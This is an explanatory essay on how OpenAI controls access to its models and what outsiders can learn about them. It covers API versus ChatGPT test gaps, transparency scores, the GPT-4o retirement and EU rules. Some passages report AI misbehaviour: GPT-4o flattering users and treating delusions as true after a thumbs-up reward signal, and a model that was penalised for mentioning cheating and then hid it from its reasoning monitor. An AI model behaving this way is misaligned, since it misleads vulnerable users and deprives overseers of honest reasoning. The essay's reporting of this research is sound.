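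OpenAI also restricts what developers may build. Its terms prohibit customers from using a model's output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI, though the business terms make some exceptions. For instance, a shop may use GPT to label its product reviews and then train a small classifier on those labels for its own use, but it may not train a general chatbot on GPT's answers and sell it.

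The rule has affected academic work too. In March 2023, Stanford researchers used text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 examples and trained a small chatbot called Alpaca on them. They released it for academic research only, partly because of OpenAI's terms.

Without the rule, a competitor could pay for a few million answers and use them to copy some of the behaviour that OpenAI had paid people to teach its models. But as OpenAI adds products, more models "compete" with it. A personal finance model would hardly have competed with OpenAI in 2022, but ChatGPT now gives financial advice based on users' own accounts.

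Since September 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers have been able to let some outside apps draw on their ChatGPT allowance, so the developer doesn't pay for those users' model use. This might have helped Jason Rohrer with the cost of Project December. It is a limited preview with selected partners, however, so an independent developer like Rohrer could not yet count on it.

### GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In its place, users got GPT-5's model router, which chose between quick and reasoning models for them. OpenAI presented this as a simplification.

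Some users complained to Sam Altman in a Reddit Q&A the next day because they had lost, without warning, a model they used every day. OpenAI (2026) later acknowledged that some relied on GPT-4o for creative work and liked its warmth. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that some users had become attached to the model, which had a reputation for telling people what they wanted to hear.

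Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever retired it. Free users, who had been able to use GPT-4o with limits since May 2024, did not get it back.

| Date | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | GPT-4o in the API |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Removed | All versions stay |
| By 12 August 2025 | Back for paying users | All versions stay |
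| November 2025 | No retirement date | Three months' notice for chatgpt-4o-latest |
| 29 January 2026 | 15 days' notice | No further change |
| 13 February 2026 | Retired, except in some custom GPTs | No change |
| 16 February 2026 | No change | chatgpt-4o-latest retired, other versions stay |
| 3 April 2026 | Retired everywhere | Other versions stay |

According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o in their custom GPTs for seven more weeks. According to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, administrators of Enterprise and Edu workspaces can also turn on selected older models for a limited transition period. Individual subscribers don't have this option.

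OpenAI repeatedly assured people that GPT-4o would stay in the API. This was true of the dated versions, but the assurance left out chatgpt-4o-latest, the version tuned for ChatGPT and the closest match to what subscribers had been talking to. OpenAI emailed developers in November 2025 that it would retire that version, and VentureBeat reported that the company had no schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI ended up removing both within three days of each other, after giving developers three months' notice and subscribers two weeks. The dated versions still available in the API might not have the personality that users missed.

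Most of these people would have found even a close match in the API a poor substitute, because they would have needed to write software or find someone else's, pay for every message and rebuild whatever ChatGPT had saved about them.

OpenAI justified the final retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but free users couldn't choose it. In July 2025, subscribers made up about 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users. If that share still held and subscribers were about as active as everyone else, 0.1% of all users would be about 2% of subscribers. Those subscribers also had to select GPT-4o themselves because it was no longer the default. Either percentage is small, and OpenAI could reasonably decide to stop using chips to run the model, though hundreds of thousands of people could still have been using it.

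There was also an argument for ending access sooner, since a model that flatters its users may harm some of those most attached to it. OpenAI had already withdrawn one update to GPT-4o in April 2025 for being too flattering. But that concern would also apply to the API, where OpenAI kept selling versions of the model. OpenAI's announcement instead cited low use and improvements in newer models, including more control over how warm ChatGPT sounds, though users could not keep the old model.

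### What researchers need

Researchers need to know which model produced their results so that others can check the experiment. With the API, they can specify a dated version of a model, write their own system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's message), and choose settings such as how much reasoning the model does. ChatGPT users get OpenAI's system prompt and settings that the company adjusts over time.

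On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT. It accidentally shortened the thinking time for the Extended setting too, and corrected the mistake on 4 February. Anyone who tested the Extended setting in the app between those dates was testing a weaker configuration under the same label. In the same period, OpenAI rewrote the default personality of the Instant version.

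The API also makes it practical to repeat a test. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so one attempt says little about how often it is right. If its true success rate is p and a researcher makes n independent attempts, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model is right half the time, testing it 20 times gives a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, and testing it 1,000 times gives about three. Typing 20 questions into ChatGPT takes a few minutes, but asking 1,000 requires a script in practice. OpenAI prohibits automated data extraction in its ChatGPT Enterprise agreement, so a researcher using that version can't simply automate the app.

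Neither ChatGPT nor the API provides the model's weights or training data. Without the weights, researchers can't examine the calculations inside the model or keep a copy after OpenAI retires it. Without the training data, they can't check directly whether it contains the questions in a test.

### The Codex API and the research exception

In March 2023, researchers learned how much they depended on OpenAI. On 20 March, the company told users that it would shut down the original Codex models three days later. It recommended its newer chat models instead.

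Programmers could usually switch to another model, but researchers had no substitute for one Codex model, code-davinci-002. It was the base model of the GPT-3.5 series, so they needed it to study what instruction tuning changed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote at the time that about a hundred academic papers had used Codex. Once the model was gone, nobody outside OpenAI and its partners could have rerun those experiments.

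After the outcry, OpenAI kept Codex available through its Researcher Access Program, but only temporarily. The company's *Deprecations* list gives January 2024 as the shutdown date for code-davinci-002. Researchers also had to apply for access, whereas earlier they had needed only an ordinary OpenAI account to repeat one another's work.

The Researcher Access Program was still running in 2025. It offered up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for a year, and OpenAI reviewed applications every three months. The credits help students who can't afford thousands of test runs, but they cover the same models that other developers use, so they don't give researchers access to retired versions or model weights.

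In October 2026 OpenAI opened a more generous programme for the life sciences, the Rosalind Academic Plan. It is open only to laboratories at US universities, and each approved laboratory gets up to 30 free ChatGPT Business seats for up to 12 months. The seats help scientists with their own research but are of limited use to people who want to study the model itself.

### Open weights from 2025

On 5 August 2025, two days before it removed GPT-4o, OpenAI released the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger one can run on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one on a good laptop. The licence lets people modify the models and use them commercially. In October 2025 OpenAI added the gpt-oss-safeguard versions, which sort content according to a safety policy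 the user writes.

OpenAI can't retire a copy of a model that somebody has downloaded. Researchers can run it on their own computers, examine its internals and repeat an experiment ten years later. This gives them much more control than the API does.

OpenAI's old objection to publishing weights, that mostly large companies could afford to run the models, doesn't apply to a model that fits on a laptop. But OpenAI still can't recall weights once it publishes them, so before the release it trained versions of the larger model to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user might achieve. It concluded that these versions stayed below its threshold for high risk.

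OpenAI released gpt-oss without its training data or base models, so researchers still can't compare the models before and after tuning as they once could with GPT-3.5. The gpt-oss models handle only text, and ChatGPT runs on different models. Researchers who study the internals of gpt-oss may learn what to look for in GPT-6, but nobody outside OpenAI can inspect GPT-6's internals to check.

### Models for approved users

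OpenAI restricts some access because people could misuse a model. It introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, when it launched the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. Security professionals can verify their identity, or companies can apply on behalf of whole teams, to use the model for work that its safeguards might otherwise block. A request to find a flaw in software looks the same whether it comes from someone who wants to fix the flaw or someone who wants to exploit it, so OpenAI uses evidence about the customer as well.

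This partly brings back OpenAI's early application reviews, although the company now examines the person more than the product. A bank's security team should have little trouble proving its identity. Doing so is harder for self-taught researchers and people who work under pseudonyms, who also find serious flaws.

OpenAI has similar restrictions for biology. It offers two of its Rosalind life science models only on select Enterprise plans, and a laboratory accepted for the academic plan still needs separate approval to use GPT-Rosalind.

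Customers can also get the results of a restricted model without being able to instruct it freely. Codex Security Cloud, introduced in September 2026, lets them use OpenAI's Daybreak Blue models to scan their code and prepare fixes, but gives them access to the models only inside the scanner. A small company gets help it could not have afforded from human specialists, and an attacker has less opportunity to repurpose the models.

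In summer 2026 the US government became involved in deciding who got a new model first. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework for giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which gave other companies a strong reason to agree to government requests.

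The restriction on GPT-5.6 was brief for ordinary users. OpenAI began giving GPT-5.6 Sol to paying ChatGPT customers on 9 July, and free users got the smaller Luna in August. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations in September, with paid ChatGPT plans and the API due to follow within days. There is no public evidence that the government asked for that delay.

A short head start can be useful if the first organisations use a new model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have it. The objection is that outsiders can't judge how the government or OpenAI chooses those organisations. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. A company left out of the first group can't tell whether it failed a security test, was too small to be considered or lacked the right contacts.

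### Use and control

OpenAI's claim that a free product widens access is literally true. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and very few of them would have opened a developer account, let alone written software to use an API. A student in a poor country is much better off with unlimited messages to a small model than with paying by the token for a better one.

Critics can reply that these people can use a model but don't have much control over it. OpenAI decides which version they get and when it disappears. It has also taken back some control, so people with personal accounts can no longer create or publish new GPTs, even on the $500 plan. Anyone who built a working routine around GPT-4o had a stronger complaint than someone who merely preferred its tone, because they had put effort into something OpenAI could withdraw with two weeks' notice.

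Developers still have more control outside ChatGPT. The API offers dated model versions, usually with months of notice before OpenAI retires them, and the open-weight models offer more control than GPT-3 ever did. Most ChatGPT users had no access to the models before the app, so even limited control is a gain for them.

The claim fits researchers better. In 2022 they could use GPT-3.5's base model through the API with little more than an account. OpenAI has since scheduled the last base models in its API, which were older and weaker, for shutdown in September 2026. It never released base versions of gpt-oss. ChatGPT's popularity is only part of the reason. Base models attract few paying customers and take up chips, so OpenAI might have dropped them even if it had kept selling only to developers.

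## What can outsiders learn about the models people use?

A researcher who tests an OpenAI model through the API may get a poor picture of what ChatGPT users see, even if the model has the same name in both places. ChatGPT is a product built around the model, so OpenAI can change ChatGPT's answers without changing the model's weights.

### Between the message and the answer

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. Several things may happen before the answer appears, though not always in this order:

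1. ChatGPT's software puts OpenAI's system prompt before the question. This text can give the model the date, describe the tone it should use and list its tools.
2. If the user has memory switched on, the software may add facts from earlier chats, such as the name of the tablets.
3. A model router may choose between a quick model and one that reasons before it answers.
4. The model may search the web, and the software then adds text from the pages it finds.
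5. Safety filters may check the question and the answer, and flag or block either of them.

An API request can contain only the question, and it goes to the model the developer chose. Developers can add their own instructions, search and saved facts, but they can't copy ChatGPT's setup exactly. The filters are partly an exception because, according to *Lost in Moderation* (2025), ChatGPT screens for hate speech with OpenAI's Moderation API, which developers can use in their own software. Researchers usually rely on copies of the system prompt that circulate online and may be incomplete or out of date.

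OpenAI introduced the router with GPT-5 in August 2025. It chose a model based on the type of conversation, how hard the question seemed, whether the model would need tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained it partly on records of when users switched models themselves. Later that year, the company began sending some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model. In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had stopped the automatic switching for Free and Go users.

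A router makes test scores hard to interpret. As a made-up example, suppose a quick model answers 70% of a set of questions correctly and a reasoning model answers 90%. If the router sends a random share q of the questions to the reasoning model, the expected score is

0.9q + 0.7(1 − q).

This comes to 72% if q is one tenth and 80% if q is one half, so OpenAI could move ChatGPT's score by eight points without changing either model.

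### The same questions, asked both ways

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares answers given through the API with answers given on the chat page. From March to May 2026, the researchers put identical questions to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by both routes. The questions came from nine tests of general ability, social bias, flattery and factual reliability. Chat pages limit how many messages a user can send, so the researchers cut six of the tests from 28,659 questions to 858. They asked each question five times through each route, in a new chat each time, and sent the API and chat-page copies within seconds of each other.

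All seven systems did worse on the chat page, by 3.4 percentage points on average. The table shows the results for OpenAI's two models. Consistency is the chance that two attempts at the same question are both right or both wrong.

| | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| API's average lead in accuracy | 2.4 points | 4.6 points |
| Consistency, API | 95.0% | 96.5% |
| Consistency, ChatGPT | 91.2% | 90.9% |
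| Social bias test (BBQ), API | 91.5% | 92.8% |
| Social bias test (BBQ), ChatGPT | 93.9% | 90.8% |

GPT-5.4's gap of 4.6 points is about as large as the average difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 in the API tests. On the bias test, GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.3 through the API but worse in ChatGPT, so someone who chose it for ChatGPT because of its API score would have picked the worse of the two.

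The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the chat page. Adding the system prompts that circulate online made the API's answers almost as inconsistent as the chat page's but hardly affected their accuracy. The average accuracy gap between the two, counting gaps in either direction, fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the temperature had no significant effect, and changing the amount of reasoning made a clear difference in only one case.

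Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the same model was running in both places, so some of the gap may come from a difference between models rather than from the parts around them. Either way, a buyer or regulator who relies on API scores has the same problem. The study may also understate the differences that ordinary users experience, because the researchers switched off memory and, in ChatGPT, all tools. They used ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, which most people don't have.

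Long conversations can differ even more. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how GPT-4o and GPT-5 respond to someone sliding into delusion or conspiracy theories. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played the user in 14 scenarios. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand, and the researchers ran the same scenarios through the API, using the models that OpenAI provides there for evaluating how ChatGPT behaves. In total, there were 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

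With GPT-4o, the API model showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT, including flattery and treating delusions as true. ChatGPT also referred users to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5, ChatGPT did somewhat worse than the API, though the difference was smaller. The sample is small and the two human graders agreed only moderately, but grading is unlikely to explain the fortyfold difference in referrals.

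Two smaller comparisons also point in different directions. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), GPT-4.1's average acceptance score for a pseudo-scientific claim was 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web. Google's Gemini 3 Pro showed the reverse pattern, with 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), seven models' answers to psychological questionnaires showed less hostility through the API than on the chat page. Because the direction varies with the model and the subject, no fixed correction to an API result can show how ChatGPT behaves.

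### From the GPT-3 paper to system cards

Testing matters more when a company publishes little about how it made a model. OpenAI used to publish much more. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, gives the model's size, number of layers and learning rate, and the computing power used to train it. It lists five sources of training text with the share from each, including 60% from a filtered crawl of the web and 3% from Wikipedia. The researchers also checked how far the training text overlapped with their tests. But the paper describes two of the sources only as collections of books from the internet.

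| Document | Model size | Training data | Computing power | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper, 2020 | 175 billion parameters | Five sources, with shares | Given | Detailed |
| InstructGPT paper, 2022 | Three sizes | Number and types of prompts | Given | Detailed |
| ChatGPT launch post, 2022 | Not given | Outline of the tuning data | Not given | Outline |
| *GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023 | Not given | "Public" and "licensed" data | Not given | Outline |
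| GPT-5 system card, 2025 | Not given | General categories | Not given | Outline |

OpenAI said in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that it was withholding the model's size, hardware, training data and training method because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was a less important reason than competition, but that he expected this to change.

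OpenAI has published more about how its models behave, mainly in system cards like the one for GPT-4. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reported tests for false statements, deception, flattery and help with biological weapons, along with results from outside testers. It described the training data only as coming from the public internet, from partners, and from users, trainers and researchers.

A patient or a teacher probably gains more from knowing how often a model makes things up than how many layers it has. But most of the test results come from OpenAI, and without access to the training data, outsiders can't rule out that it included some of the test questions.

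### OpenAI's transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index tries to measure how much companies disclose about their foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford and other universities check for 100 pieces of information about each company's main model and give the company a point for each one it discloses. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) divides these into three groups: the resources that went into the model, the model itself, and its distribution and use.

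| Edition | OpenAI model | OpenAI's score | Average of all companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | GPT-4 | 48 | 37 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4 | 49 | 58 |
| December 2025 | o3 | 35 | 41 |

For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in 2023, the researchers searched for public information about the companies' models. For the second, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked companies to submit reports instead, and many disclosed things they had never published before. The eight developers in both editions raised their scores by 19 points on average, but OpenAI's score rose by one point.

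The drop in 2025 is harder to interpret because the test changed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) replaced 55 of the 100 items, kept nine as they were and made several others stricter, so a company that disclosed as much as before could have lost points. Still, Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points on the same new list, while OpenAI lost 14. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025) points out that OpenAI fell from second place to second-to-last among the six companies scored in all three editions.

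In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), OpenAI's weakest area was disclosure of how it makes its models. It earned at most three of the 34 points for data, computing power and other resources, and none for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. The index gives every item equal weight, so a public organisation chart counts as much as a test of the model's risks. A score of 35 is therefore a count of disclosures and a poor measure of how useful they are.

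### Did ChatGPT make OpenAI more secretive?

OpenAI was secretive about its models before it launched ChatGPT, so the consumer product does not fully explain the secrecy of the GPT-4 report, which came out less than four months after the launch. OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights in 2020, and in March 2022 it put the first GPT-3.5 models into its API without publishing a paper, disclosing their size or even giving them a new name. At both times it was mainly selling to developers.

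The 2025 index gives the consumer explanation some support. Four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) earned, on average, about five times as many points for disclosing resources as the other nine companies. Business customers may insist on this information before they buy. But IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs are also not competing to build the most capable model, so they may have less to lose by explaining their methods. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, but it too received at most three of the 34 points.

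ChatGPT probably made secrecy more attractive, mainly by increasing competition. Once it had shown how large the market was, details that might help a rival build a similar model became more valuable. This fits Sutskever's ranking of competition above safety as a reason for withholding details about GPT-4. But OpenAI would have had strong rivals and expensive research to protect even if it had sold GPT-4 only through the API, so we can fairly say only that ChatGPT sped up a change that had already begun.

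### Did GPT-4 get worse?

OpenAI also changes its models after release, and outsiders have struggled to measure the effects. In the summer of 2023, many users complained that GPT-4 was getting worse. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, computer scientists at Stanford and Berkeley, seemed to confirm this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (2023). Despite the title, they tested the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through the API rather than in ChatGPT.

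The first draft of "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" reported that GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a number is prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4% between March and June 2023. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Newspapers reported the results as proof that GPT-4 had gotten worse.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found problems with both measures. All 500 numbers in the first test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The March version usually answered "prime" and the June version usually answered "not prime", so the change looked like a collapse in ability. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added 500 numbers that were not prime. On the mixed set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about the same as random guessing. The critics were right that the first figures exaggerated the change, but the drop was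 still large.

The programming result was less reliable. The June version of GPT-4 tended to put formatting marks around its code, and the researchers had counted any program with such marks as a failure. Once they removed the marks, about 70% of the June programs worked, up from 52% in March, so GPT-4 had become better at these problems.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capability, or what it can do with the right prompt, from its behaviour, or what it does with a particular prompt. OpenAI can change a model's behaviour without reducing its capability. Such a change is still a problem for a developer whose software directly ran code written by GPT-4 and broke in June, or for a ChatGPT user whose usual prompts stopped working.

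Kirgis and colleagues found a more dramatic change in 2025. In August, the API version of GPT-5's chat model showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour on an automated test called Spiral-Bench. When they repeated the 14 scenarios in October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful by a similar margin. OpenAI broke no promise, because the name gpt-5-chat-latest doesn't refer to a fixed version. But anyone who quoted the August result in October would have been describing a model that was no longer available.

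### The update that flattered users

OpenAI itself misjudged an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it knew something was wrong. It rewrote the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

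OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of why a ChatGPT update made the model sycophantic, or prone to telling people what they want to hear. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores answers with several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, and OpenAI believes the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

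A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, the honest reply wins. If the main signal has a weight of 60% and the thumbs signal 40%, the totals are:

- honest reply: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68
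- flattering reply: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Training now moves the model towards flattery, although the main signal still ranks the honest reply first.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of ChatGPT users, who seemed to like it. That trial had much the same weakness as the training signal, since people who enjoy flattery will rate it highly. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company approved the update because of the good test and trial results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

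OpenAI had not announced the change properly because it expected people to notice little difference. By its own count, it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, all under the same name. It promised to explain even subtle updates, test for sycophancy, and treat personality problems as grounds for stopping a release. Willison (2025) had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but was delighted with the second, which he compared to a good report on a service outage.

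ChatGPT contributed to the failure by supplying the thumbs-up data, but it also exposed the failure. Within a weekend, users found a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed, and so many complained in public that OpenAI had to explain itself. A developer who noticed the same fault in an API model might have written to OpenAI privately or just changed the prompt.

### Hidden reasoning

Since September 2024, OpenAI has also withheld some of the text its models write. When it released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. API customers didn't get the full text either, although they paid for its tokens.

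In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI gave three reasons for hiding its model's raw reasoning from users: user experience, competitive advantage and the chance to monitor the model's thinking. Monitoring is useful because if a model writes down a plan to deceive someone, a person or another program reading its reasoning may catch it. But if OpenAI trains the model to keep its reasoning polite, the model may learn to omit the plan and still carry it out. OpenAI therefore wants to avoid training the reasoning in this way, so the reasoning may contain things the company doesn't want to show the public.

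OpenAI's later research supports the worry about training. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it could keep cheating but stop mentioning it.

This is a good argument for not training the reasoning to look nice, but a weaker one for hiding it, because OpenAI could let researchers read the reasoning without training it that way. Competition better explains why OpenAI doesn't show outsiders the original reasoning, since a rival could train its own model on it. OpenAI's behaviour also fits that explanation, because it began showing more detailed summaries only after DeepSeek had attracted a large audience with a model whose reasoning anyone could read. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models do show their full reasoning.

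A model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer, so readers may trust it too much. But a user who asks ChatGPT to compare two loans could use the full reasoning to find the step where a calculation went wrong, which a summary may skip.

### What a large audience makes public

Reports from ChatGPT users have revealed problems that standard tests barely covered. In the summer of 2025, newspapers described people whose delusions had deepened during long conversations with chatbots, and some families sued. When Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT that October, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. They credit the improvement to decisions OpenAI made after public criticism. But GPT-5 still flattered users about once per turn and rarely challenged what they said.

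In May 2024 OpenAI also published the first version of the Model Spec, a detailed description of how it wants its models to behave. Outsiders can use it to tell whether a model's behaviour is a fault or a policy. For example, the Spec already told models not to be sycophantic in April 2025, so critics could show that the GPT-4o update broke OpenAI's own rules. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, with faithfulness to what people intend as the foundation, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Spec only describes OpenAI's aims, so someone still has to test whether ChatGPT meets them.

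Outsiders also learn from OpenAI's studies of how people use ChatGPT, and a firm that sold only to other businesses might have had much less to report. But they can't check the figures because they can't see the conversations. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The public will learn what these assessors are free to publish.

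### New duties in Europe

ChatGPT's size now also brings legal duties. On 31 August 2026, the European Union designated it a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search feature alone had 159.1 million users in the EU.

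OpenAI will have to assess the risks that ChatGPT poses to elections, minors and mental health, among other things, and act to reduce them. It must also pay for independent audits and publish a searchable collection of its ads. Approved researchers will be able to request internal data for studies of these risks. Other researchers will have a right to publicly accessible data on ChatGPT's interface, but there may be little of it because most conversations are private.

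It is unclear how far the rules apply beyond search. Many ChatGPT conversations don't involve a web search, and the Commission calls the product a hybrid service. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to include the chat function in its risk assessment anyway, because the law covers systems related to the search engine. They are not neutral, since they had proposed this kind of designation three years earlier. The Commission has yet to show how it will apply the law.

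The EU's AI Act covers the models themselves. Since August 2025, a company that releases a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to:

- keep technical documentation, including the model's size and architecture and the computing power used to train it, for regulators who ask for it
- give developers the information they need to build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
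- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Companies with the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can inspect models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

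Regulators can therefore demand much of what OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report, while the public gets only the summary of the training data. OpenAI would owe them this information even if it sold its models only through an API, whereas its duties under the Digital Services Act depend on ChatGPT's audience. If the data requests work as the law intends, researchers will be able to study the product people in Europe use, with its system prompt, search and filters in place.
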